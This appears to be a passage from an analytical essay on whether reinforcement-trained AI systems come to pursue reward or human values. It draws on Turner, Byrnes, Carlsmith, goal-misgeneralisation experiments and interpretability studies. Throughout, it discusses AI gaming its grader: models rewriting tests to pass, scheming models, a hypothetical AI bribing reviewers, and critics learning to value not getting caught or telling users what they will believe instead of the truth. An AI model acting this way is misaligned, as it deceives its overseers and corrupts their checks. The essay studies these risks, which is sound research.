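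If Turner is right about this, one argument that reward is the easier goal is much weaker. People often assume that training human values into an AI would first require a program that scores behaviour correctly according to those values, which nobody knows how to write. But children develop human values without such a program, and Turner argues that these values arise from reward circuitry in the brain that doesn't describe them. A soldier who throws himself on a grenade to save his friends isn't maximising his brain's reward, although past rewards helped make him someone who would do that. By the usual definition, his values are failures of inner alignment, and Turner points out that the only process known to have produced human values did so through such failures.

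That shows it can happen, at least in brains. An engineer still can't tell from it which rewards would produce honesty in a neural network, and Turner calls this the main unsolved problem. People can also train a dog without knowing what it cares about afterwards, and it may well care about the treats.

The human evidence is more mixed than the example of the soldier suggests. The same essay describes a woman whose doctors implanted an electrode in her brain to relieve chronic pain and gave her a control for the current. The stimulation was intensely pleasurable, and over two years she neglected her husband, her children and her own hygiene, and developed a sore on the finger she used to adjust the current. Turner uses the case to show that the brain's reward system would be terrible to maximise. But it also shows how quickly ordinary values can give way once someone has direct access to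 something like the reward channel, which is close to what Byrnes expects to happen with his button.

Turner's pizza test for a reward optimiser also creates some difficulty for his argument. In a footnote, he guesses that most people would choose the pleasure of pizza without the pizza, unless they were really hungry. He adds that he doesn't know how pleasure relates to the reward signal in the brain, but thinks they are different things. If they turned out to be closely related, people would look more like reward optimisers than his main argument implies.

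### Nobody knows how to install reward either

In *Some of my disagreements with List of Lethalities*, Turner accepts that nobody knows how to reliably make a superintelligent AI learn values compatible with human ones. But he replies to Yudkowsky that nobody knows how to make a trained agent reliably care about its reward either.

This symmetry matters because the claim that reward is easier compares two goals. Listing the ways training for honesty can go wrong, such as proxies and misjudged examples, covers only one of them. Training for reward can also leave an AI with a proxy. It might come to want to pass tests, please users or get a particular phrase in the rating model's output, none of which is the reward itself.

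Turner goes further in *Inner and outer alignment*, where he calls complete inner alignment to a grader "anti-natural". He expects trained agents to pick up many values, each influencing decisions in some situations. If so, an agent that cares only about reward would be about as hard to produce as one that cares only about diamonds. He expects reward to be among an AI's weaker, secondary values. Byrnes's recommendation to switch off every other source of reward is an attempt to deal with this difficulty.

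Nobody has shown how to install either goal, but designers seem to have more ways to work on reward. Byrnes has written down a procedure for making an AI want the button pressed, although nobody has tried it on the kind of AI he has in mind. Designers also control the grader, so they can create as many training episodes as they like in which earning high reward requires something other than doing the apparent task. To do the same for honesty, they would have to label each episode correctly, including the ones in which a lie looks convincing.

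### Agents that learned neither goal

The best-known experiments used small agents playing video games. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) used CoinRun, a platform game in which the player starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The only reward was 10 for reaching the coin. The researchers trained agents with PPO on 100,000 generated levels for 200 million steps, always placing the coin at the right-hand end next to a wall. When they then moved the coin to random places, the agents still dodged the enemies and obstacles competently, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

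The raw scores can be confusing because an agent heading right often runs into the coin by accident. In a later repetition, *CoinRun* (2023), a similar agent got the coin in 59.13% of levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. The authors think this small gap may exist only because the trained agent was better at avoiding monsters and lava.

These agents were trained with a correct reward but learned to pursue neither the reward nor the coin. The box-and-key environment from the first section, which comes from the same set of experiments, shows the same result with a different proxy. In another test, Langosco and colleagues rewarded agents for reaching a yellow line in a maze, then made them choose between a red line and a yellow gem. The agents chose the gem 89% of the time. Colour and shape had always gone together in training, so the choice depended on which feature happened to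 be easier for the network to use.

The most interesting result for the dispute about reward is that the CoinRun agents' critic and policy learned different proxies from the same rewards. Across 950 images, the critic gave high values to the end of the level, and whether the coin was visible made no discernible difference. The researchers then built levels with a wall that the agent could walk through. The critic gave its highest value to standing at the wall, but the policy continued to the right in all 114 cases where it reached the wall.

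This counts against the argument from salience in the previous section. The coin was visible and the agent touched it immediately before every reward, much as the AI in Byrnes's scheme sees a button press before every reward, yet the critic attached value to the wall. This is probably because the wall was also always there and predicted the reward equally well. An engineer who followed Byrnes's plan would therefore have to vary everything around the button, or the AI might come to value the room it is in. A little variation can help a lot, though. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of training levels, the agents became much better at pursuing it.

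CoinRun is weaker evidence about reward as a goal than people sometimes suggest. The agents did not form the goal of getting reward, but they could hardly have done so, because they saw only the screen, had no memory and had never been given any text about reinforcement learning.

*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes a stronger test, because the agent received its past reward as an input. The agent had to visit coloured spheres in a certain order, and during training it could follow an expert bot that knew the order. The researchers then replaced the expert with a bot that visited the spheres in a wrong order. An agent that wanted reward would have noticed the penalties and tried something else. The agent instead kept following the bot, collected more and more negative reward, and did far worse than an agent that moved at random.

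Even here, following the bot worked so well in training that the agent probably had little chance to learn what the reward input was useful for. Shah and colleagues also caution that they designed many of their examples to produce this kind of failure, so the examples are weak evidence of how often it happens.

Another of their experiments bears on Byrnes's reply that an AI which never stops learning will correct its mistakes. An agent got reward for chopping down trees, which grew back more slowly when few were left. As it became competent it cut down nearly everything, and its reward stayed close to zero for a long time before it learned to chop sustainably. Continued learning did eventually fix the goal in that case. But when the researchers changed the rules so that a cleared forest could never regrow, the agent drove the trees extinct, and further learning could not bring them back.

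These results don't rule out an AI that ends up wanting something very close to reward. Shah and colleagues describe a hypothetical programming AI that learns to want people to click "merge" on its code and later steals money to bribe them. The experiments do show that a correct reward is compatible with many goals, and that training can produce one nobody chose.

### Where the argument stops

In September 2023 Turner added a note to *Reward is not the optimization target* to say that the essay addresses model-free policy-gradient methods, such as PPO and REINFORCE. "Model-free" means that the agent doesn't choose actions by predicting their results with an explicit model of the world. In the essay itself, Turner wrote that he had also looked at a few set-ups with such a model and thought the main lessons carried over, although he expected the set-up to have a large effect on which values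 an AI develops.

The lessons carry over only partly to an agent that plans with a critic. In REINFORCE, the reward only scales an update, whereas a planning agent uses the critic's estimate of future reward to choose its actions. That still doesn't make reward the goal, because the critic can be badly wrong about plans the agent has never tried. But training on reward leads much more directly to acting on an estimate of reward in this agent than in the coding assistant from the example.

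A program does optimise reward if its designers build it to search through possible futures and pick the one with the highest total according to the reward formula itself. Turner accepts this for AIXI, a theoretical agent defined as a reward maximiser, but replies that real training doesn't produce AIXI in the limit.

The more pressing exception today is pretrained language models. An update can't strengthen a newly initialised robot's thoughts about graders, because it has none, but a language model has learned about graders from text before its first reward. Turner wrote in 2022 that pretraining changes the starting point in a way he had not yet tried to analyse.

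A small extension of the policy-gradient example shows why this matters. Suppose the logit for merging the lists properly, compared with the alternative, is

$$z = w_1 x_1 + w_2 x_2$$

Here x₁ is 1 if the network recognises that merging would finish the task, and x₂ is 1 if it predicts that merging would score well. Both weights start at 0, so neither input affects the choice. The assistant merges the lists and gets a reward of 1. For this policy, the formula increases each weight by the probability of not merging (0.5) times the corresponding x. If the network makes no prediction about its score, x₂ is 0, so the update raises w₁ to 0.5 and leaves w₂ at 0. As with Turner's robot, training strengthens an interest in the task without creating one in reward. If the network predicts a good score, both weights rise to 0.5.

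In the second case, the prediction did not influence the decision that earned the reward, but the update gave it some influence anyway, simply because it was present. Turner originally wrote in his essay that reward strengthens the computations that led to it. In November 2022 he added a correction that this is not true in general, and he now writes that reward makes certain kinds of actions more likely in certain kinds of situations. The correction weakens his argument about the trash robot, because an AI that has never acted for the sake of reward could still begin to do so if it was predicting its reward at the time.

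Language models seem able to make such predictions. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) tested whether models can tell what an imperfect evaluator will accept, and found that training on instructions and human feedback appears to strengthen the signal.

Turner also points out, against his own view, that if training covers many different tasks, all of them could strengthen a thought about reward, while a thought about mazes or sonnets would be strengthened only by its own task. Suppose the assistant succeeds once at each of five tasks, and each task has its own feature alongside a shared prediction of scoring well. By the same arithmetic, the weight on the shared prediction reaches 1.60, while the weights on the task features range from 0.50 for the first down to 0.20 for the last. But training would strengthen anything else the tasks have in common just as much,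 including the thought "this is what the user asked for".

### Whether cheating models prove Turner wrong

When language models began to cheat on programming tests, many people took it as evidence against Turner. He drafted a post conceding that some of his predictions had failed, but then decided that they hadn't. In *2025-Era "Reward Hacking" Does Not Show that Reward Is the Optimization Target* (2025), he argues that the phrase "reward hacking" had misled people, including him, and that the models were gaming the specification of their task, which his essay was never about. In an earlier comment, posted under the name TurnTrout, he says that such an AI is optimising for something like passing the tests. He also objects to comparing it with people who cut corners for money, because those people already wanted money.

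This is consistent with what he wrote in 2022, but it makes his prediction harder to test, because a model whose goal is to pass tests and a model whose goal is reward will both rewrite the tests if they can. Olli Järviniemi, who reviewed the 2022 essay favourably, does count the test-hacking of Claude 3.7 Sonnet as a real example of reward-seeking, and he thinks various forms of reward-seeking are very likely. He still endorses the essay's basic point, which he takes to be that reward is not by definition the goal and that anyone who expects it to become the goal has to argue for that.

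That point seems well supported. The policy-gradient formula doesn't require an agent to represent reward, and the video-game agents show that a system can train successfully on a correct reward and end up pursuing a different goal. Turner's prediction that reward will be at most a secondary motive is much less well supported. His best arguments for it concern an AI that starts with no concept of reward, which isn't true of the AIs that companies now train.

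Byrnes thinks he and Turner are both right, since a desire for the button can be avoidable even if engineers could produce it on purpose. He thinks their positions differ partly because they have different algorithms in mind. His hidden-button variant is a way to produce the outcome Turner expects, where the AI cares about the work.

They still disagree about how well that recipe would work. Turner expects an AI rewarded for putting trash away to care about putting trash away. Byrnes thinks it would learn to value seeming to have put trash away, because the reward depends on what the grader can see. Similarly, Turner hopes the AI would learn not to misbehave, while Byrnes thinks it would learn not to get caught. The CoinRun results don't settle this, but they don't support Turner's more hopeful view. Those agents learned neither reward nor the intended goal, even though the goal was only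 to touch a coin.

So Turner's case removes the presumption that reward is the easier goal, but gives no reason to presume that human values are easier. For a pretrained model, the two-weight example works the same way whether x₂ stands for "this will score well" or "this is honest". An update can strengthen either thought if the model already has it, so it matters how readily a model trained on human text can represent each one.

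## The case that human values cost little more to represent than reward

People who hold this view think that a model pretrained on human text already has concepts of honesty and kindness, because those concepts help it predict what people write next. Training would then only have to make the model act on one of them, just as it would with the concept of reward. Which goal is easier to train therefore depends on how hard it is to connect each concept to the model's choices.

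### Defining a concept and pointing to it

Carlsmith compares pleasure with wabi-sabi, a Japanese idea about appreciating imperfect, impermanent beauty. Pleasure may be the simpler concept, so a network may need fewer parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) to represent it. But once a network has learned both concepts, it isn't obvious that aiming at pleasure takes fewer parameters than aiming at wabi-sabi. Either goal could amount to "go for that", plus the information needed to specify what "that" is.

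Carlsmith also estimates an upper limit on how many parameters a concept takes up. Suppose a model with a trillion parameters uses at most 1% of them for concepts as complex as honesty, and contains at least 10,000 such concepts. Honesty then takes up at most about a million parameters, or one millionth of the model. A model with a much simpler goal would use those parameters too, because it needs the concept anyway.

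### Counting the bits

The length of a pointer to a concept is easy to calculate if a model has a numbered list of concepts and can reach all of them equally easily. With a million concepts on the list, picking out any one of them, whether "reward" or "kindness", takes about 20 bits, because 20 yes-or-no choices distinguish 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, possibilities.

Suppose training also prefers simple goals, and gives a goal that takes b bits to specify a starting weight of

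$$w = 2^{-b}$$

Each extra bit needed to specify a goal halves its starting weight. Reward and kindness each take one pointer, of about 20 bits, so they start with the same weight and simplicity gives no reason to expect one over the other. A goal that combines honesty, kindness, fairness, privacy and respect for people's choices takes five pointers, or about 100 bits, plus more to specify how to trade them off. Even without those extra bits, its starting weight is lower than a single concept's by a factor of about 2⁸⁰, or roughly a million billion billion.

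Whether 80 bits matters depends on the training data. Each example that fits the longer goal twice as well as the shorter one cancels one bit, so 80 such examples would close the gap, and training runs contain far more examples than that. But the gap remains if both goals lead to the same behaviour on every example. This is a problem for values, because the data will rarely fit them better than a goal of scoring well. If training had to teach values as a list of separate concepts, simplicity would still favour reward.

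The third position therefore relies on pointing to values indirectly. *What Values May an AI Learn?*, an essay in an introductory series on alignment that began in December 2025, quotes the philosopher William Frankena's list of things people value for their own sake. The list has more than thirty entries, including health, friendship, freedom and adventure, so pointing to each one would take over 600 bits. An AI that models a particular person could instead use that model to judge its plans. Representing "what this person would want" might take two or three pointers, and the essay agrees that this is much less complex than specifying the values directly.

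The indirect goal still needs careful wording. According to the essay, people have urges as well as values they endorse on reflection, and an AI that served the urges might give them addictive films. The goal also has to rule out making people easier to satisfy by changing what they want. These conditions probably add fewer than thirty pointers.

### What Carlsmith means by simplicity

The weights above are based on the assumption that training favors goals with short descriptions. Carlsmith thinks discussions of this topic are often vague about what "simple" means, and he separates three notions of simplicity.

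Re-writing simplicity measures how long a program would be if someone rewrote the network's algorithm in a language such as Python. Evan Hubinger, whose analysis Carlsmith is responding to, uses this notion. The main problem with re-writing simplicity is that a goal that takes one line in one language might take fifty in another. Parameter simplicity measures how many of its parameters the network uses for the algorithm. Carlsmith often prefers this measure because training actually has to allocate parameters.

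Trivial simplicity means only that a hypothesis was more probable to begin with. If anyone in a town might be the murderer, "a man did it" is simpler in this sense than "a man with brown hair and a dog did it". Calling reward simple in this sense only restates the belief that training is likely to produce reward-seekers.

Training probably does favour parameter simplicity to some extent. A network that spends fewer parameters on its goal has more left for earning reward in other ways, and Carlsmith finds this the most convincing reason to care about simplicity. He also mentions experiments suggesting that randomly initialised networks lean towards simple functions before training begins. A theoretical result called the Levin bound has been used to explain this:

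$$p(f) \le 2^{-K(f) + c}$$

Here p(f) is the probability that randomly chosen parameters implement the function f, K(f) is the length of the shortest program for f, and c is a constant that doesn't depend on f. Carlsmith suspects the bound is close to trivial, because one can choose an encoding that gives short descriptions to whichever functions were already likely.

Carlsmith estimates that the difference in simplicity between goals is very small. Suppose a model has 2⁵⁰ concepts, about a million billion, that could become goals. Each can have a 50-bit label, so even at one parameter per bit, pointing to an average concept takes at most 50 more parameters than pointing to the simplest one. That is one twenty-billionth of a trillion-parameter model. He concludes that schemers can probably have simpler goals than other models, since almost any long-term goal gives a schemer a reason to perform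 well, but that this advantage may be quite small.

Fifty parameters is a tiny share of the model, but under the exponential weighting rule from the previous calculation, 50 bits changes a goal's starting weight by a factor of a million billion. How much the difference matters therefore depends on how strongly training favors simplicity. Carlsmith doesn't assume the exponential rule. If training only tends to use fewer parameters where it can, a difference of 50 will have little effect, and small differences in which concepts are active during training will matter much more.

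If training very strongly favoured simple goals, and "maximise hydrogen" happened to be the simplest long-term goal, training should produce AIs that want hydrogen even when every task is about collecting gold coins. Carlsmith is sceptical of this, and a trained AI's goal does seem much more likely to have something to do with its training. One could reply that concepts which come up often in training become simpler to use as goals, but Carlsmith points out that this helps the intended goal as well as reward, since both come up constantly.

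### Are all concepts equally accessible?

The 20-bit figure depends on the assumption that every concept is equally easy to reach, which is almost certainly false. Carlsmith describes a model whose internal database lists simple concepts first. Pleasure might be entry 15 and wabi-sabi entry 125,355, so their labels would take about 4 and 17 bits. Under the exponential rule, that 13-bit difference would make pleasure about 8,000 times more likely. But he sees no particular reason to think that networks store concepts this way, or that concepts that are simple to represent are also simple to point to.

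Labels could instead be shorter for concepts the model uses more often. An efficient code gives a concept that accounts for a fraction p of all uses a label of −log₂ p bits. If kindness accounted for one use in 10,000 and the reward in AI training for one in 100,000, their labels would take 13.3 and 16.6 bits, so kindness would take fewer bits to specify as a goal. Those frequencies are invented, but people surely write more about kindness than about AI training. Reward could end up with the shorter label after months of reinforcement learning in which the model keeps predicting what a test suite will accept.

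The word "reward" also leaves out much of what a reward-seeker has to represent. People use it in writing for bounties, bonuses and dog treats, none of which would help the coding assistant score well. The assistant needs something closer to "the score that the grader in my training gives to this reply". To represent that, it needs a model of the training process and must recognise that it is the system being trained. If the score, the grader, the AI itself and the current episode each need a pointer, the goal takes about 80 bits to represent, four times as many as the single concept of kindness.

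A goal of kindness needs extra pointers too, because it has to specify whom to be kind to and what to do when kindness conflicts with finishing the task. A capable model may also have learned "what will score well here" as a single concept, just as it may have learned "what the user is hoping for". So either goal can need fewer bits, depending on which phrases the analyst treats as one concept. The bit counts do show that a one-word name is poor evidence that a goal takes few bits to represent.

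Besides representing its goal, an AI has to reason about how to pursue it. Carlsmith notes that a schemer has to reason about why reward is useful and when to stop cooperating, which might take parameters that an AI pursuing the task directly would not need. A reward-seeker needs some of the same reasoning, since it has to work out what the grader will reward. A model that already understands graders may need almost no extra parameters for this.

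### An objection to both sides of the calculation

Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope challenge this style of argument in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024). They mainly target the argument that training will probably produce schemers because so many different goals would lead an AI to scheme. They reply that, by the same reasoning, neural networks should never learn to add.

Their example is a network trained on 992 problems in four-digit addition. There are 100 million possible problems and 19,999 possible answers to each, so an enormous number of functions get all 992 right, and almost all of those functions fail on the remaining problems. Someone who treated every function as equally likely would expect the trained network to fail too, but it generalises. Tom Goldstein and colleagues found some networks that generalise badly by deliberately training them to do badly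 on data outside the training set, and these were often quite close to the good networks that ordinary training finds. Training is evidently much more likely to produce some functions than others, and counting the possible functions doesn't show this.

The pointer arithmetic makes a similar assumption when it gives a million concepts equal weight. If assuming that all entries are equally likely is a bad way to predict which function a network learns, it may also be a bad way to predict which goal it learns. This weakens both the conclusion that reward and kindness start out equally likely and the claim that reward starts out more likely because it is simple. Belrose and Pope make the same criticism of simplicity arguments for scheming. If short descriptions are defined as those of likely outcomes, calling a goal simple only repeats that it is likely. If simplicity means something else, someone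 has to show that training tends to produce simple goals.

Belrose and Pope also doubt that networks have a "goal slot", a separate place to store a goal. A network with one would have to keep general machinery for pursuing goals it doesn't have, and networks usually perform better when training shapes the whole system for its task. They think that talk of an AI's goal is mostly a way of summarising its behaviour. On that view, an AI has many habits that apply in different situations, and there is no pointer to count. Carlsmith also doubts that anyone should rely heavily on the picture of pointers and databases.

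Even an AI with an explicit inner objective might not scheme to achieve it. Belrose and Pope describe a hospital system that asks a language model for several operation plans, estimates how likely each is to cause a lawsuit, and picks the plan with the lowest estimate. They expect that asking for many more plans would turn up odd ones that exploit errors in the estimate, such as cleaning the operating room forever and never operating, but they don't expect the system to blackmail the hospital to prevent lawsuits. Similarly, a network could use an internal estimate of its score to choose between replies without scheming to raise its score.

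They claim that deep learning is strongly biased towards networks that generalise as people want. This holds for addition, but the CoinRun agents generalised in a way nobody wanted when the coin moved. Their objection weakens confident predictions based on counting much more than it gives reason to expect good goals.

### Natural abstractions

The arithmetic also works only if "kindness" is already on the model's list of concepts. A perfect simulation of every molecule in a forest contains all the information about its trees, but nothing in it is labelled "tree". To pick out the trees, someone would have to specify which patterns of molecules count as trees, and that would take about as much information as defining a tree from scratch. The alignment researcher John Wentworth uses this example in *Alignment By Default* (2020) to show that a model can predict human behaviour perfectly without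 representing human values in any convenient way.

Real neural networks seem to be easier to work with than the simulation. Researchers have found that networks of many different designs represent trees with a single neuron or a simple direction in their internal activity. Wentworth explains this with natural abstractions, which are summaries of a thing that keep only the information that matters far away from it. For example, whether a tree is an oak makes a predictable difference to someone across the field, but the exact positions of its molecules do not. Systems with limited memory that have to predict distant things, whether brains or neural networks, will tend to find the same summaries. The natural abstraction hypothesis is that this happens widely, so AIs will mostly think in concepts people would recognise.

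Wentworth expects "human" to be a natural abstraction, with human values as a component of it, much as branching patterns are a component of trees. One reason for doubt is that evolution assembled human values from whatever happened to help people reproduce. He answers that trees are an evolutionary mess too, and "tree" is still a useful summary. He gave about a 70% chance that networks trained for prediction end up with a simple representation of human values.

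Training still has to make that representation the system's goal. Wentworth imagines a second stage of training on data about what people want, with the system able to use everything it learned from prediction. The data will be flawed, but the system might do well by using the concept of human values it already has. The data would have to be good enough to pick out human values, yet noisy enough that the system doesn't learn to model how people produced the data. Wentworth warns that there may be no data that meet both conditions. He put the chance of success at 10 to 20% if the system has a simple representation of human values, and at about 10% overall.

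Whether a model keeps human values as its goal despite the grader's mistakes depends on how many more bits it takes to describe the grader's quirks than to point to human values. If the quirks take 60 extra bits, a model that favors short descriptions might treat a few mistakes as noise and keep values as its goal. After enough mistakes, modelling the grader takes fewer bits than treating them all as noise. Training runs have become very long since 2020, which probably narrows Wentworth's window. A model trained on a lot of text about what graders like may also need far fewer than 60 extra bits to describe the quirks.

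Even someone who accepts the 70% figure should therefore expect this route to fail most of the time. Simple pointers make human values a plausible goal for training to produce, but they also make "what the grader will approve of" easy to represent.

### The pointers problem

Carlsmith uses "pointer" to mean a link from an AI's goal to one of the AI's own concepts. Wentworth uses the word differently in *The Pointers Problem* (2020), where he asks what a person's concepts refer to in the world, and how an AI with different concepts could aim at the same things.

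The difficulty is that people care about things they infer and never observe directly. Wentworth wants people he will never meet to be happy, which a photograph of smiling faces doesn't guarantee. Statisticians call such quantities latent variables. Suppose an AI asked someone to rank several possible futures based on pictures of them. The person might rank a future with a genocide in an obscure country as highly as one without it, because none of the pictures show the genocide. If a few pictures do show news reports of mass graves, the AI might conclude that the person wants killings to stay out of the news.

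A latent variable may also refer to nothing in the real world. Someone might value the happiness of ghosts and not be satisfied by an AI that merely convinced them the ghosts were happy, but there are no ghosts for the AI to make happy. Wentworth thinks working out what such concepts correspond to, if anything, is the main conceptual obstacle to alignment, and that these pointers are harder to work out than the values themselves.

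Reward is a more definite goal than human values, an advantage that the bit count misses. A language model can pick out "the happiness of ghosts" with 20 bits, because people have written about ghosts, but the short description doesn't make the goal definite. The reward that enters a training update is a number in a computer's memory, and an engineer can check it. Fairness and human flourishing are more definite than the happiness of ghosts but less definite than that number. An AI could share people's concept of flourishing exactly, including its vagueness, and still face cases that the concept doesn't settle.

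Reward's advantage is smaller for everyday requests. If a user wants two customer lists merged without duplicates, the customers are real, and whether two records describe the same person is usually a matter of fact. The pointers problem is much less serious for doing what a user plainly means than for ambitious readings of "human values", such as what people would want if they had more time to think, where it is most serious.

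### Why niceness may be less simple than it seems

*What Values May an AI Learn?* gives the opposing case for an agent that, like Byrnes's, has a separate critic. The agent is a chatbot with a model that predicts the user's replies, and its critic learns to predict reward from the model's internal "thoughts".

The essay uses honesty as an example. To value honesty, the critic has to detect when the chatbot's words differ from the model's beliefs. The model has probably computed that difference already, because it helps predict how users will react, so the critic can learn to use it fairly easily. This supports the third position, but the model also has beliefs about what the user believes, and it has probably compared the chatbot's words with those too. "Say what the user thinks is true" is therefore about as simple as honesty. It also predicts users' ratings better than honesty does, because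 users can penalise only the falsehoods they notice.

Other kinds of niceness may be harder to represent than the most similar alternative goals. "What the human wants" might mean what the person would like if they knew all the consequences of the AI's actions, which is more complicated than whether they will like the text in front of them. Similarly, it is hard to say how a critic would calculate "follow instructions as intended".

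The essay attributes the feeling that niceness is simple to human brains. People hesitate to lie even when they are sure of getting away with it. The essay's preferred explanation is that imagining someone's disapproval triggers a negative reward in the brain. An AI without such circuitry has no reason to find honesty the obvious solution. The biologist Michael J. Wade once selected groups of insects for low population size, which some earlier biologists had expected to produce restrained breeding. Instead, the adults evolved to eat eggs and larvae, a solution that did not seem natural to people.

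The essay's author expects love and laughter to be harder for an AI to learn if it lacks the matching circuitry, and suspects that kindness and helpfulness are less natural concepts than they seem to people. But the author guesses that helpfulness isn't extremely complex, and worries more that the critic will learn a messy set of patterns that matches no human concept.

A reader's comment on the essay raises perhaps the most important objection to using natural abstractions here. Networks converge on concepts like "tree" because trees are part of the world they are predicting. A critic predicts reward, a single number, so it has much less structure to learn from. The critic will probably use the model's concepts, since it takes the model's thoughts as input, and the natural abstractions hypothesis makes it likely that kindness is one of them. But the hypothesis doesn't determine which concepts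 the critic will value, so kindness may not become the goal.

Another commenter replies that single-number scores from a capable judge can carry a lot of information over a whole training run. A reward of 0 or 1 carries at most one bit per episode, but a million episodes can carry up to a million bits, and picking one concept takes only 20. The scores can therefore carry enough information, but the result depends on whether they ever distinguish kindness from what looks kind to the judge.

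The essay's author acknowledges that its case is also weaker for current language models. The critic in the example starts from scratch, whereas a language model has no separate critic and begins by imitating human reasoning. The author thinks this imitation explains much of why current models are mostly nice. The third position is therefore strongest for a language model that has had a modest amount of reinforcement learning, and weakest for Byrnes's scheme, in which the programmers reset the critic to zero.

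### What researchers have found inside language models

Researchers can look for these concepts directly by measuring a network's internal activity. Lambert describes persona vectors, which represent character traits as directions in that activity. A program starts from a plain-language description of a trait and collects activity from two groups of replies, one showing the trait and one not. The persona vector v is the difference between the two averages. To change the model's behaviour, an engineer adds a multiple of it to the activity h while the model is running:

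$$h' = h + \alpha v$$

A positive α strengthens the trait and a negative α suppresses it, without retraining. Later work produced vectors for both ends of each Big Five personality trait, such as extraversion, and found that the vectors could be combined.

This is good evidence that it takes little information to point to a character trait inside a network. A short description is enough to locate something in the network that changes its behaviour in the described way, which is hard to explain if the network has no usable concept of the trait. It is weaker evidence about goals. A model that an engineer steers towards kindness may talk kindly without caring about anyone's welfare. Lambert's description also concerns steering from outside, whereas training would have to make the model favour the trait on its own.

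There is comparable evidence for something close to reward. In *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026) trained a small network to read a language model's internal activity and predict whether its answer would be correct. The network predicted about as well when it read less than 1% of the model's neurons, which they call value neurons. Other neurons tracked changes in the chance of success. In one example, a neuron's activity rose when the model found a crucial step and fell when it made a logical error, much like the prediction error in temporal-difference learning.

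Xu and colleagues then switched off the top 1% of value neurons in one layer at a time, in a 7-billion-parameter model trained on mathematics. Accuracy on a set of mathematics problems fell from 75.2% to an average of 20.3% across four layers, but only to 74.6% when they switched off the same number of random neurons. In another test, on one layer, reasoning scores fell by 16 to 40 percentage points while factual recall hardly changed. The researchers call this causal evidence preliminary, partly because the chosen neurons may overlap with ones that have unusually large activity for other reasons.

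The findings make it more plausible that a model represents something like "this will score well" when training updates its weights, as the two-weight example in the previous section assumed. But "reward" in this study means a correct answer. A model could track its chance of being right without representing a grader, and an assistant that cared about the user would need to track it too. Also, a neuron that predicts success is not itself a desire for success.

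Other experiments suggest that some traits are easier to reach than others. In emergent misalignment, training a model on a narrow set of bad examples makes it behave badly on many unrelated questions. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that the bad behaviour spreads unevenly. They could use a model's internal activity on particular questions before the narrow training to predict how well aligned its answers to those questions would be afterwards. So the model's starting state influences where new behaviour appears, which fits badly with the idea that all concepts are equally accessible.

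This doesn't establish that models have fixed internal concepts. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that differences in reply length largely explained why a few well-behaved examples seemed to realign misaligned models almost immediately. After correcting for length, the researchers could again push models into misalignment and back out repeatedly, but they found only limited evidence for a stable internal signature of the misaligned state.

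The closest thing to a real measurement of pointer cost comes from Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*. They define the complexity of a task, given a model, as the length of the shortest program that reaches a target score when it can use the model:

$$C(T_\delta \mid \theta) = \min_{P}\ \{\mathrm{len}(P) : \mathrm{score}_T(P_\theta) \ge \delta\}$$

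Here T is the task, δ is the target score, θ is the model's parameters, and P is a program with access to them. Nobody can compute the true minimum, so the researchers look for short programs and treat their lengths as upper bounds. A program of 4,358 bits, about half a kilobyte, brought the pretrained model Olmo3-32B to 72.2% on school mathematics problems. Without such programs, the pretrained models they tested scored between 2.6% and 29.6%.

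This supports the idea that a pretrained model already contains most of what it needs and that a small amount of information can bring it out. However, 4,358 bits is over 200 times the 20 bits in the toy calculation, and the amount of information needed rose steeply with the target. A smaller model needed programs of about 6 gigabytes before its score stopped improving. If the same is true of values, making a model kind most of the time could take little information, while making it kind in nearly every situation could take a great deal. Vergara-Browne and colleagues also found that further training after pretraining reduced the information needed for strong performance by several orders of magnitude. Training can therefore make one behaviour much easier to reach, and months of scoring by graders might do this for reward-seeking.

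Their tasks were mathematics, translation and following instructions, and none tested values. In principle, the same method could compare the two goals by finding the shortest program that makes a model act kindly and the shortest that makes it pursue its grader's approval. But scoring kindness would require a reliable measure of it, and designers who had one could use it as the reward.

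## Whether training favours reward over values, and over reward's close neighbours

If a pretrained model can represent honesty as a goal about as simply as reward, which one training favours may depend on how well each fits the training data. Reward has an advantage here because graders make mistakes, and a goal that predicts those mistakes fits the data better than one that doesn't. But some things correlate with reward even more closely than honesty does, and the data often can't separate reward from them.

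### How much a grader's mistakes matter

*What Values May an AI Learn?* explains how the goal of saying what the user will believe could displace honesty in a critic that learns from a person's ratings. When the chatbot tells a lie that nobody notices, the rating is higher than a critic that scores answers on honesty would predict, so the update reduces the weight it gives to honesty. The update has the same effect when the user wrongly marks down a true answer. A critic that scores answers on how believable they are predicts the rating correctly in both cases.

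A small calculation gives an idea of the size of the effect. Suppose a person grades 1,000 answers. In 970 cases the honest answer is also the one the user will believe. In the other 30 the two differ, and the grader always sides with the believable one. Suppose also that each goal allows a 1% chance that any grade will fail to match it. The 970 answers then favour neither goal. In each of the other 30, the believable goal gave the actual grade a probability of 0.99 and honesty gave it 0.01. In bits, each of these answers favours the believable goal by

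$$\log_2 \frac{0.99}{0.01} = \log_2 99 \approx 6.6$$

Thirty of them add up to about 199 bits. If each extra bit of description halves a goal's starting weight, as in the previous section, the believable goal ends up with more weight than honesty even if its description is nearly 200 bits longer. For comparison, pointing to five separate values took about 100 bits.

The result doesn't depend much on the 1% figure. The gap would still be about 194 bits if the assumed error rate were 3% for honesty, which is how often the grades actually conflict with it, and zero for the believable goal.

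Byrnes makes a similar point in *"Behaviorist" RL reward functions lead to scheming* (2025). He thinks a preference for simplicity can decide between goals when there is no other evidence, but data that distinguish the goals will override it. The game-playing program MuZero can learn that touching the ghosts in Pac-Man is bad except when they turn blue, so a much more capable AI could surely learn that breaking rules is bad except when nobody will notice.

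This only works if the grader's mistakes are predictable. If the grader slipped on 30 answers at random, an AI couldn't predict which ones, whatever its goal, so honesty would be at no disadvantage to competing goals. But people's mistakes tend to follow patterns, as MIRI notes in its list.

The calculation also assumes that training compares finished goals and keeps the best, but real training adjusts a network step by step and can reward only what the network tries. Alex Mallen, in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (2025), points out that many current models probably finish training without learning some kinds of cheating that would have scored better, because they never tried them. Mallen therefore treats fit to the reward as an important influence on an AI's motives, but not the only one.

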